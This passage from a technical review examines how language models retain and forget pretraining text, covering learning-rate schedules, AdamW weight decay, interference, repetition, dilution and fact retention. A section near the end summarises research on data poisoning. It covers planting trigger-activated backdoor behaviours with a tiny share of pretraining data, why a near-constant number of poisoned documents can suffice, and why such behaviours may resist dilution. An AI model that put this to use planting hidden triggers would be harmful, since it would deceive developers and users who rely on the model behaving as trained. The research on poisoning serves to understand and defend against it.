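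To test whether the valley was also the best place for useful data, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters under each of three schedules, putting 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mix in a different tenth of the run each time. Under every schedule, the model that received this data at the valley best predicted new text of the same kind. So a final snapshot can be a good guide to where to place data, as long as the schedule stays the same. The depth of the valley was much less useful for comparing runs with different training settings.

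A model can remember examples from just before a sudden drop in learning rate especially well, because it learns them at the old rate and later examples change it less. When Jagielski and colleagues cut an image classifier's learning rate tenfold every 30 passes through the data, it forgot examples from just before a cut much more slowly than others. But it forgot examples from just after a cut faster than usual, and forgetting took about two passes to return to normal. The researchers suspect that the model is less stable for a while after a sudden change in rate.

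In other language models, late text kept a clear advantage. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (*The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, 2024) trained a model without one batch of data, then resumed training from several checkpoints, adding the batch at each one. The loss on that batch fell sharply and then climbed back, as in the OLMo 2 run, but the models remembered the batch better when it came later. Wei and colleagues found their models remembered text from the last quarter of training best, and Lesci and colleagues saw the strongest final effects for the most recent text.

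A plausible reason for the difference, at least in the last two cases, is that the learning rate was still fairly high when training or measurement stopped. Wei and colleagues ended their runs with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. Lesci and colleagues measured the final effect at step 95,000 of a 143,000-step schedule, before the models started a second pass through the data. In both cases the last documents still produced sizeable updates, with little training afterwards to undo them. But the models, texts and numbers of copies also differed, and no one has repeated the OLMo 2 experiment with only the schedule changed.

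### Comparing placements at the end of a run

Suppose researchers insert trait documents into the first tenth of one run and the last tenth of another, and both finished models behave equally well. The amounts of forgetting could still be very different, as in the OLMo 2 run. A developer doesn't need to know how much was forgotten to reuse exactly the same recipe, but does need to know to train for longer, use a different schedule or add another stage.

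In the OLMo 2 run, the late documents' 82% retention partly reflects how little training followed them, so it doesn't show that their effect would last. The remaining effect of the early documents had already persisted through about 20,000 steps. It may be more durable, since Lesci and colleagues found that the average effect of a text levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw it. Early and late documents with equal effects at the end of a run could therefore differ if training continued.

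Comparing the two groups after equal training since insertion, instead of at the end of the run, can change the answer. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports such a case in models with 405 million parameters, though it involves temporary weight decay rather than documents. At the end of the run, starting the weight decay 20% of the way through had worked better than starting it at the beginning. The order reversed when the models were compared after equal training since the weight decay ended. Comparing at the end of the run is right for choosing a placement in a run of fixed length, but comparing after equal further training is a fairer test of how well something lasts.

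How much placement matters at the end of training also depends on how strongly the training recipe makes the model forget. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) trained a small network on identical examples in different orders, with extra copies of some patterns placed early, evenly or late. Without added forgetting, late placement ended only 0.019 ahead of early placement. With a little forgetting added at every step, the network gave those patterns a probability of 0.72 with late placement and 0.42 with early placement.

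Intermediate checkpoints help, but they can understate what a model has retained, because its parameters keep jumping around while the learning rate is high. *Octen-WebGR* reports accuracy of 57% to 61% during one round and 64.1% at its end, after the rate had come down, and recommends evaluating only checkpoints with a lowered rate. To measure a forgetting curve this way, researchers would need to branch off a short extra run that lowers the rate at every point of interest, with and without the inserted documents. For trait documents, it takes less compute to record their log-likelihood gain against a control soon after insertion and again at the end of training. This works even at checkpoints where the model can't yet answer questions about its behaviour, although it measures memory of the text rather than the trait itself.

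## What sets the speed of forgetting?

Models forget a document through weight decay, which shrinks the contribution of every earlier update, and through interference from later documents. One can calculate the effect of weight decay exactly from a run's settings, but has to measure interference in experiments. Models forget faster than they would from weight decay alone, so interference must cause much of the forgetting, especially in the first few thousand steps after the model trains on a document.

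### The finished model as a weighted sum

Most developers of language models use AdamW, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) that includes weight decay:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ, where uₜ = m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θₜ is the parameters after step t, ηₜ is the learning rate at that step, and λ is the strength of weight decay, often 0.1. The update direction uₜ is computed from m̂ₜ, a running average of recent gradients, and v̂ₜ, a running average of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because m̂ₜ is divided by the square root of v̂ₜ, a parameter moves by roughly ηₜ per step whether its gradients are large or small.

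The bracket (1 − ηₜλ) is slightly less than 1, and it multiplies everything that earlier steps put into the parameters. Applying the rule twice shows the pattern:

θ₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ)θ₀ − (1 − η₂λ)η₁u₁ − η₂u₂

The random starting parameters θ₀ have shrunk twice, the first update once, and the second update not at all. After T steps, the parameters are

θ_T = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_T x_T + (what is left of θ₀)

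cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏ⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ (1 − ηⱼλ)

where xᵢ = −uᵢ/λ is the update direction from step i, rescaled, and ∏ tells us to multiply the brackets for all steps j after step i. The weights cᵢ and the weight left on θ₀ add up to 1. The finished model is therefore a moving average of its past updates, as Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, pointed out. At a constant learning rate, the average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps.

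Because ηλ is so small, the long product is almost exactly exp(−λΛ), where Λ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps after step i.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate is 0.0003 for the first 80% of the run and then falls linearly to zero (ignoring warm-up). After an update at step 10,000, the model takes 70,000 steps at the full rate and 20,000 at an average of half that rate. Λ is then 21 + 3 = 24, and the share of the update that survives is exp(−2.4), or about 0.09. The last column of the table compares each update with an undecayed one made at the peak rate.

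| Position in the run | Learning rate (share of peak) | Share left after later decay | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The update made just before the learning rate starts to fall has the largest weight in the final average. Later updates have hardly decayed, but they were smaller to begin with. Updates from the first half of the run make up 23% of the average, those from the next three tenths 44%, and those from the last fifth 26%. The random starting parameters make up the remaining 7%.

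Developers choose weight decay to get a good model, and this choice also determines how far back the average reaches. Wang and Aitchison trained a 124-million-parameter model on a quarter, a half and all of a web corpus. The best weight decay was lower with more data, but the best averaging period stayed at about the same share of the data. A developer who retunes weight decay for a run twice as long would therefore roughly double the number of steps the average covers.

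### Real forgetting is faster than weight decay

Bordt and colleagues call the product in the formula the cumulative weight decay. They reasoned that once a document's update has shrunk to nothing, the model should no longer depend on that document. The number of steps this takes follows from the settings. The product is certain to be below a chosen share δ after

ln(1/δ) / (λ · average learning rate)

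steps. At the peak rate of the example above, it takes about 154,000 steps for an update to shrink to 1%, which is longer than the whole run.

To test whether models forget at this speed, they continued training their 124-million-parameter model with four different weight decay settings, starting just after it had trained on the benchmark questions. Stronger decay made the model forget much sooner. Their graphs cover only 120 steps for the strongest setting but 62,500 steps for the usual 0.1. With every setting, the model's advantage on questions it had seen 144 times shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay product, so the product gave an upper limit on retention.

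The learning rate schedule and weight decay setting are enough to calculate how much of an early update remains at the end of training, so forgetting can be roughly estimated even in models that are too expensive to experiment on. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to about zero by the end. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, this was true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those stretches.

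In the 124-million-parameter model, by contrast, even the random starting values still contributed to the model's parameters after 15 Chinchilla multiples. Yet the model had lost its entire accuracy advantage on the inserted questions after five multiples of clean text, so weight decay can't explain all of that loss.

Bordt and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. An early document slightly changes the parameters at which the model computes every later gradient. The weighted sum treats the later updates as fixed, but they would have been different without the early document. A document's own update can therefore shrink to zero while the document still influences the path of training, as the stray point did in the k-means example.

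The experiment partly answers the objection, since the model stopped predicting the old questions better than new ones. But applying the limit to OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B extrapolates from one small model, and the old questions may still influence a model in a more general way after it forgets their wording.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides further evidence that weight decay reduces retention. In 1-billion-parameter models built like OLMo 2, the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text shrank steadily as weight decay increased. The smaller gap could mean that the models forgot faster or that they memorised less in the first place. The experiment by Bordt and colleagues better distinguishes these two explanations because all four versions started from the same model, which had already learned the questions.

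### Predicting which text a model retains best

Bergsma and colleagues tried to predict the curves described in the previous section, which show a finished model's loss on each batch of its training data. They call such a curve the training re-evaluation curve:

L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

Here Bₜ is the batch from step t and θ_T denotes the final parameters. A low point marks text the model has retained well.

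If weight decay were the whole explanation, the curve would be lowest where the weight cᵢ is highest. This turned out to be half right. With a given learning rate schedule, the shape of the curve depended mostly on

τ = 1/(ηλT)

which is the averaging period as a share of the run. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size altered the curve in the same way, provided that τ changed by the same amount. By contrast, large changes to the running averages inside AdamW hardly affected the shape.

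An update's weight in the parameters did not predict how well the model retained text from early in training. In one experiment, the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell to zero, so these weights rose and fell too. For text seen near the end of the run, the loss dipped wherever the weights were high. The model had largely forgotten text seen earlier, even though the updates from that text still had considerable weight.

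Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to what they call minimizer drift. An update corrects the model as it is at that moment. As the other parameters change, the correction may remain but stop helping, or even make the prediction worse.

Their formula for the curve combines the two effects:

predicted loss = 1 − c(t̂)^p · t̂^m

Here t̂ is the share of the run completed when the model saw the text, and c(t̂) is the weight from the AdamW formula. A value of 1 means the model has retained nothing. The exponent p, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much the weights matter. The drift term t̂^m reduces the effect of early text, especially when m is large.

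A power law with two inputs, τ and the number of training tokens per parameter, gives an estimate of m. It was fitted to models with 111 million parameters, then used to predict the curves of larger ones. The correlation between predicted and actual curves was 0.97 at 111 million parameters and between 0.98 and 0.99 from 610 million to 3.3 billion. With a single fixed m for all runs, it was only 0.84 at 610 million, so the size of the drift term matters. The formula predicts the shape of the curve but not its depth. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.94, when a fit for linear decay was applied to cosine decay.

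A comparison of two 3.9-billion-parameter models gives the most direct evidence of drift. Both trained on the same data with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so each update had the same weight cᵢ in both models. One model started from random parameters and the other from a checkpoint already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The curve followed the weights closely in the already trained model, but only near the end in the new one. This makes sense if a model changes less late in training, so that corrections stay useful for longer.

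The formula also shows why a model often best retains text from shortly before the end of training. The latest text loses the least to drift, but when the learning rate falls to zero, the last updates are too small to have much effect. In the 100,000-step example, the weights alone put the best-retained point at 80% of the run. Adding the drift term with m = 5 (an invented value) moves it to about 92%. With a constant learning rate, both the weights and the drift term would put it at the end of the run.

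Llama 3 405B may be an extreme case of text that came too late. Meta tried ending training on practice questions for two maths benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH, which helped its 8-billion-parameter model a lot but did nothing for the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered only 40 million tokens. With a batch size of 16 million, that is about three steps, during which the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The learning rates of those steps add up to about one millionth. The peak learning rate in the example above is hundreds of times larger than that sum.

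This explanation is plausible, but no one has retrained the model with the questions placed earlier. A model that large may also have had less to learn from them.

In theory, developers could use the formula to design a learning rate schedule that makes a model retain all its training text equally well. The rate would have to fall steeply, so that the larger updates from early text made up for the later drift. The OLMo 2 midtraining run came close to this by coincidence. Bergsma and colleagues don't recommend aiming for it, because schedules that steep have produced worse models in earlier work. They suspect that some forgetting is useful because it removes updates that no longer fit the model.

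### Forgetting without weight decay

If λ is zero, an update from the first day of training stays in the parameters at full size, and only later updates can cancel its effect. *Octen-WebGR* reports that the search model from the previous section, which learns which web address belongs to a query, was trained this way and still forgot a great deal.

Its developers measured forgetting against Λ, the sum of later learning rates that also appears in the shortcut for weight decay. In the first round of training, an address usually stayed among the model's top ten answers until Λ reached about 0.29. The model had forgotten half of the addresses by the time Λ reached 0.42, and nearly all once Λ passed 0.56. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, these values correspond to 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps.

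In the third round, the model saw some examples early in the final stretch, when the learning rate was already falling, and then trained for another 5,900 steps. At the peak rate, that many steps would have been enough to erase them. Because the later learning rates were so low, the model retained these examples as well as it retained ones it saw later, so the number of steps alone would have been a misleading guide to how much it forgot.

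The developers also tested whether the model forgot because it lacked capacity. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on collections of 2, 8 and 32 million addresses, showing each query twice. Accuracy was much lower for the larger collections, partly because more addresses resembled each other. To remove that difficulty, they looked only at the first of the two codes in each address, which always has the same number of possible values, and compared examples followed by equal amounts of training. Going from 8 to 32 million addresses then no longer reduced what the models retained, so the extra addresses caused forgetting only by adding training steps.

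To separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the amount of text in each, the developers retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with half to four times the original batch size and a 4-billion-parameter model with twice the original size, scaling the learning rate in proportion. As Λ rose from 0.035 to 0.21, the smaller model retained 67% to 72% of what it had gained from each example, whatever the batch size, and the larger model retained 65% to 66%. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the updates could move the parameters rather than on how many examples went into each update. This would be expected with AdamW, since the size of its steps depends mainly on the learning rate.

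Between those two values of Λ, the models lost about a third of their gain, while a weight decay of 0.1 would have shrunk the updates by less than 2% (1 − exp(−0.1 × 0.175)). By this rough comparison, interference erased the gain much faster in this model than weight decay would have.

Forgetting may be slower in ordinary pretraining. Every example for the search model had the same format, and training on each one changed the probabilities of the same set of address codes. A news article and a piece of computer code have less in common, so training on one may cause less forgetting of the other. The thresholds also depend on the model and its settings, so 0.42 is not a general half-life. The more general result is that the sum of later learning rates predicts forgetting better than the number of steps or tokens does.

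Models also forgot without weight decay in other experiments. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), models continued training on 40 million tokens of Korean text, and disabling weight decay did not change how much they forgot. Weight decay has little effect in such a short run, so this mainly shows that interference can cause forgetting without it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), models pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on only one of them, lost the other in much the same way with and without weight decay.

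### Why equal learning rates can cause unequal forgetting

Summing the learning rates treats every later step as equally harmful in proportion to its rate, but the state of the model matters too. Bergsma and colleagues show this with a more general version of the running average from the earlier sections:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜhₜ) θₜ + ηₜhₜ θ*

Here θ* is the parameter value that best suits the current batch, and hₜ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameter moves away from θ*. In the earlier example, the curvature was always 2. The rule has the same form as AdamW's, with curvature in place of weight decay, so higher curvature means faster forgetting at the same learning rate.

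In this picture, the drift since a given batch depends on the learning rate times the curvature, summed over the rest of the run. The sum in *Octen-WebGR* is the same quantity with the curvature held constant. The similarity between the two explanations is encouraging because the groups worked on very different tasks.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that curvature increases when developers lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for the same number of steps. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. For SmolLM, a family of small open models, forgetting increased suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

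A low final learning rate can therefore protect a late document from the rest of pretraining, but it may also make the model forget that document more easily if the next stage raises the learning rate again. The size of that next rate matters too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with only 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, each time to a set loss. The models forgot less English when the learning rate was high for English and low for Spanish, although lowering the Spanish rate further brought smaller and smaller benefits.

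### Optimisers with a longer memory

The choice of optimiser also affects forgetting. AdamW usually averages gradients with a decay rate of 0.9, which gives half the weight to about the last six gradients. After a few dozen steps, a document's gradient contributes almost nothing directly to new updates.

Pagliardini and colleagues changed this in their optimiser AdEMAMix. It keeps AdamW's short average, m₁, but adds a much longer one, m₂:

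m₂ ← β₃m₂ + (1 − β₃)g

update direction = (m̂₁ + αm₂) / (√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the current gradient, and α, typically between 4 and 10, sets the influence of the long average. With β₃ = 0.9999, the last 6,930 gradients carry half of the weight in that average, so each document keeps changing the parameters for thousands of steps after the model trains on it.

In the single-batch test described in the previous section, the loss on the batch fell more sharply at first under AdamW than under AdEMAMix, but then rose faster. The effect lasted longer under AdEMAMix and made more difference to the finished model, so the immediate effect alone would have been a misleading measure of how much the model retained under each optimiser.

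AdEMAMix slowed forgetting without reducing general performance. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it on 101 billion tokens did about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. Lengthening AdamW's single average didn't work, because the optimiser then responded too slowly to recent gradients. The researchers warn that a long memory could be a disadvantage if the training data changes suddenly, as can happen when developers switch to a new mix for midtraining.

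The ranking of optimisers may depend on the amount of pretraining data, though. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser. Models trained with Muon performed better after fine-tuning when the pretraining run was short, but AdamW models overtook them with enough pretraining data.

### Weight decay or interference?

Weight decay speeds up forgetting, but it's hard to say how much of this effect comes directly from shrinking old updates. Weight decay also keeps the parameters small, so a later update of the same size changes the model more. Wang and Aitchison proved a version of this for networks whose output stays the same when all their parameters are multiplied by the same number. Once the starting values no longer matter, only the product of learning rate and weight decay affects how such a network learns, so doubling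 the weight decay is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. Real language models only partly meet the rescaling condition, but interference from later updates probably caused some of the faster forgetting that Bordt and colleagues saw with stronger decay.

The two processes also seem to matter over different periods. Interference can remove a large part of a document's effect within a few thousand steps, but forgetting curves often flatten after that. If interference kept its early speed, almost none of the effect would remain after a long run. Weight decay removes the same share of what remains for every unit of Λ, so it doesn't slow down. In the example run, an update made halfway through loses 70% of its size to weight decay by the end, even if no later document interferes with it.

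That would explain why Bordt and colleagues' small model forgot a great deal without weight decay, but lost the last of its accuracy advantage only when weight decay was used. This explanation is tentative because no one has measured both processes separately over the whole pretraining of a large model.

Weight decay shrinks the update from a document by the same proportion whether later text contradicts the document, repeats it or is unrelated to it. Interference does depend on the later text, which speeds up forgetting if it pushes the parameters in a conflicting direction and can renew what the model learned if it pushes them in the same direction.

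## How do repetition, spacing and corpus size change what is kept?

Repeating a document later in training is the surest way to renew what a model learned from it. Each extra copy adds roughly the same amount to the document's effect on the finished model, at least up to a few dozen copies. A larger corpus weakens this effect, because the model has more time to forget between copies and after the last one.

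### How much each extra copy adds

In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times, never twice in the same batch. They again compared each paper with its matched partner.

| Copies | Effect in the finished model (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
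| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A fitted power law had an exponent of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.04. The effect showed no sign of saturation, although it must have a limit, since no token can have a probability above 1.

Text the model had already trained on seemed to benefit from one more copy almost as much as new text did. Inserting one extra copy of Wikipedia pages that were already in both the pretraining and midtraining data raised their log-likelihood by 0.0164 nats per token, and inserting four raised it by 0.0669. New Wikipedia pages gained about 0.018 from one copy.

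Detecting individual papers takes more copies than measuring the average effect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test identified 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The effect was about seven times larger at eight copies than at one, but the variation between papers also nearly doubled. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy, and one or two unusual papers could shift the threshold. Even with eight copies, if only 1 in 500 candidate papers had been in the training data, 87% of the papers it flagged would be false alarms.

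Verbatim recall can appear quite suddenly even though each copy adds the same amount to the log-likelihood, because small gains in the probability of each token multiply over a whole passage. For a 50-token passage with the average gain, one copy makes the exact wording about 3 times as probable, eight copies about 2,900 times, and 32 copies about 6 × 10¹⁵ times. A passage can therefore go from practically impossible to likely when the number of copies doubles a few times.

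### The same copies in a larger corpus

Bordt and colleagues measured how repetition affects accuracy by scattering test questions at random over the whole training run. For models trained for one Chinchilla multiple each, the table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was on these questions than on questions the models had not seen.

| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Gain from 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
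|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 6 | 15 | 38 | 54 |
| 350 million | 45% | 11 | 25 | 44 | 51 |
| 774 million | 49% | 16 | 32 | 44 | 47 |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 16 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

The gains from 144 copies are smaller in the larger models only because every model reached about 96% accuracy on those questions and the larger ones started higher. In the more informative columns for 4 and 12 copies, the largest model gained at least twice as much as the smallest, even though it trained on about 13 times as much text and each copy therefore made up a far smaller share of its data.

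The effect of repetition grew with model size and shrank with more training data. With training data held at 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, 12 copies added 18 points at 2 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of training tokens and made no detectable difference at 15 times the optimal number.

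Wei and colleagues found the same dilution effect with a wider range of texts. They inserted the same texts, about 80 million tokens including repeats, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They recommend dilution as another way to protect sensitive text.

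Dilution lowers a text's share of the corpus and also lengthens the gaps between its copies. A text with 256 copies came up about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger one. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarer copies from that of longer gaps, though the two are the same effect if forgetting between copies is the cause.

In the 500-billion-token corpus, a larger model offset dilution, with eight times the parameters doing about as much for memorisation as four times the copies. A simple loss test could pick out book passages with 16 copies in the 8-billion-parameter model about as well as passages with 64 copies in the 1-billion-parameter model (AUC 0.73 in both). The corresponding AUCs were 0.90 and 0.93 for biographies, and 0.86 and 0.75 for exam questions.

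Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 design for about seven Chinchilla multiples, again with test questions scattered over the run. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The similar-sized model in the table, trained for one multiple, gained 16 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies. The two models also differed in training data and question format, so only the direction of the difference, a smaller gain with longer training, is reliable.

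Their results also qualify the finding that a model can completely forget contamination. They trained the model on another group of questions only between the first and second multiples, and those with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage after five more multiples. Oddly, so did the questions with four copies, but not those with 12 or 36. The researchers suspect that the groups differed in some other way, so part of the remaining advantage may not come from memory.

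### When the number of copies matters, and when their share does

A simple calculation helps to reconcile these results. Suppose each copy has an initial effect g, which then fades exponentially, falling to 37% after S tokens of further training. If n copies are spread evenly over a run of T tokens, the effect at the end is about

n · g · (S/T) · (1 − exp(−T/S))

The part after g is the average retention of the copies. It does not depend on n, so doubling the number of copies doubles the final effect, as Banaei and colleagues found.

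Corpus size, T, matters little when the run is short compared with S. Doubling T from 0.2 S to 0.4 S lowers average retention only from 91% to 82%, so the final effect depends mostly on the number of copies, n. When the run is much longer than S, the model has forgotten most copies by the end. Doubling T from 10 S to 20 S halves average retention from 10% to 5%, so the effect depends on n/T, the frequency of the text in the corpus.

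S also grows with model size. In the earlier comparison of two OLMo models, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If developers increase the training data in the same proportion, as the Chinchilla rule advises, T/S stays the same and a fixed number of copies should keep its effect however large the corpus becomes. If the data grows but the model doesn't, the effect is diluted. The table above fits the first case, since the gains from a few copies did not shrink as models and data grew together.

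The formula is only a rough guide because forgetting slows over time, the learning rate changes during a run, and accuracy doesn't rise linearly with log-likelihood.

### Does spacing help?

People usually remember material better when they spread practice over time than when they cram it into one session. Bordt and colleagues found signs of something similar in language models. They grouped their scattered questions by the average position of each question's copies in the training run and compared the groups' accuracy gains. Questions with an early average position had the smallest gain, as expected from forgetting, but those with a middle position had a larger gain than those with a late one. They concluded that the model remembers a text better when its copies are spread as evenly as possible.

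Average position is an imperfect measure of spacing, though. Copies with a very early or very late average must be clustered, but an average near the middle can come from copies at regular intervals or from a cluster in the middle. The learning rate could also explain an advantage for copies in the middle, whether or not they were spread out, because late copies produce smaller updates.

More direct comparisons give little evidence that spacing itself helps retention. In *Hubble*, copies packed into the last quarter of training were retained better than evenly spread ones. In *Learning Under Forgetting*, which used a small synthetic network rather than a language model, evenly spread repetition ranked between early and late repetition when forgetting was switched on.

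Banaei and colleagues' data allow a comparison of spacing that depends less on whether copies were placed early or late. They inserted 60 papers four times each within a window covering 1% of midtraining, or about 240 steps. The average effect was 0.0757 nats per token, compared with 0.0802 for papers whose four copies were not confined to such a window. If both groups varied about equally, the difference is about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A much larger sample would be needed to rule out a modest benefit from spacing.

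Even if spacing has no special effect of its own, spreading copies out also makes the result depend less on choosing the right moment, because some copies come while the learning rate is still high and others come late enough to survive.

### Repeating a fact until the model learns it

Most experiments fix the number of copies in advance and then measure what the model retained. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead chose how well the model should retain one set of facts and let a program adjust the number of insertions during training.

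The researchers wrote 16 questions about four texts describing invented people and things, which a model could hardly answer without having seen the texts. They had another language model paraphrase each text 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers and compared it with a target that rose linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end. If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the program halved it. The researchers later limited how much the number could change at once, because doubling had caused sudden spikes.

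The measured probability followed the target with a lot of noise and ended at 0.05. The finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. To reach this result, the program inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each of the four texts. Each text's share was 0.003% of the training data and contained thousands of paraphrases.

Throughout the run, the program inserted roughly 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps. Some of these tokens offset forgetting and others helped the model reach the rising target, but the experiment doesn't separate the two amounts. Holding the target constant after an initial rise would measure more directly how many tokens it takes to maintain a fact. The total may be higher than necessary, since the small model that wrote the paraphrases may have made them less informative than human-written ones.

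This was one of ten experiments in the same training run, and together they changed 1.8% of the training data. To test whether the experiments affected one another, the researchers briefly trained an existing checkpoint on each experiment's data in turn and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant cross-effects, although the method was unsuitable for one of the ten. The finished model answered 55.2% of unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments. Controlled insertions can therefore share a run, which greatly reduces the compute they need, provided that they target different behaviours.

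### Why poisoned documents seem to resist dilution

Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour, often one that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Research suggests that a larger corpus protects against poisoning less than it would if dilution always worked.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted several such behaviours by changing 0.1% of the pretraining data, and for one of them 0.01% was enough. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced these results in their shared run. The trigger made their model repeat the contents of the prompt, one of the planted behaviours, much more often. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like an unpoisoned one. The attack also worked on a version with only 179 million parameters.

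The main result of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the corpus. If so, collecting more clean text makes the attack only a little harder.

This need not contradict the dilution results. The calculation above suggests that a fixed number of copies can have the same effect in a much larger corpus if the model grows with it. Poisoned documents also reinforce one another because the model learns the same response to the same trigger from all of them, whereas most of the texts inserted in *Hubble* were unrelated.

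Related texts can strongly reinforce one another, as one of the *Hubble* test sets shows. Many of its questions shared the same opening sentence, and the researchers accidentally inserted questions with the same opening different numbers of times. Models trained with the insertions answered more than half of the never-inserted questions correctly, while models trained without them answered almost none correctly. A few hundred documents that teach one behaviour may therefore count as a few hundred exposures to it, even if no two are identical.

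A third possible reason is that later training interferes little with the response to a rare trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so later training gives the model few examples of how it should respond. The poisoned model also behaves normally on other text, so the planted behaviour causes few errors that training would correct. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that canaries containing a rare token were easier to detect than those containing a random one. This fits the idea but is indirect evidence, because a rare token also makes a small effect easier to measure.

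Rarity alone doesn't prevent forgetting, since the language model of Jagielski and colleagues soon forgot its random-token canaries. But it had learned them only weakly, whereas a successful poisoning attack starts from a strongly learned behaviour. A rare trigger also shares most of the network's parameters with ordinary text, so later updates and weight decay can weaken the response to it. Wei and colleagues, citing Souly and colleagues, say that the order of training data matters for poisoning too.

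The successful attacks in the shared run provide little evidence about how long a planted behaviour lasts without reinforcement, because the poisoned documents were spread throughout training. To test whether a rare trigger makes the behaviour last longer, researchers could teach a model the same behaviour with a rare trigger and with a common phrase, stop inserting both sets of documents at the same point, and compare how quickly the two responses fade during clean training.

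## Are facts kept longer than exact wording?

Facts don't clearly outlast their exact wording. In the most detailed experiment, a model's memory of a fact, tested with a reworded statement, faded about as fast as its memory of the sentence it had trained on. But a model can use a fact more flexibly if it has seen the fact worded in different ways. Its parameters can also still partly store a fact after the model can no longer answer questions about it.

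### Invented facts in a real pretraining run

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a statesman called Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The models continued on the original data in the original order, except that the passages replaced part of some batches.

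Over 1,000 steps, the models trained on 40 of the passages ten times each in identical copies, another 40 ten times each in different paraphrases, and the remaining 40 only once each. Then 1,500 steps of ordinary pretraining followed.

The researchers tested each passage with 15 sentences whose last few words were missing, and recorded the log-probability that the model assigned to the right ending. Five came straight from the passage, and five stated the same facts in other words. The other five required the model to combine several statements, for example to name the formal agreement that resulted from Zorgon's diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

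The probability of the right ending jumped each time a model trained on a passage, then declined until the next copy. The jump was largest for exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for combinations. When the copies were paraphrases, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared.

### How fast the facts faded

The researchers tested the model at every step, so they could find the peak after the last copy. It comes a few steps late, because AdamW keeps applying a document's gradient for a while. They call the share of the gain that remains t steps after the peak retainability:

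R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending, "before" is the moment before the first copy, and "peak" is the highest ℓ within 50 steps of the last copy. R is 1 at the peak and 0 once ℓ has fallen back to its value before the first copy.

Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell roughly along a straight line:

R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₀ / t)

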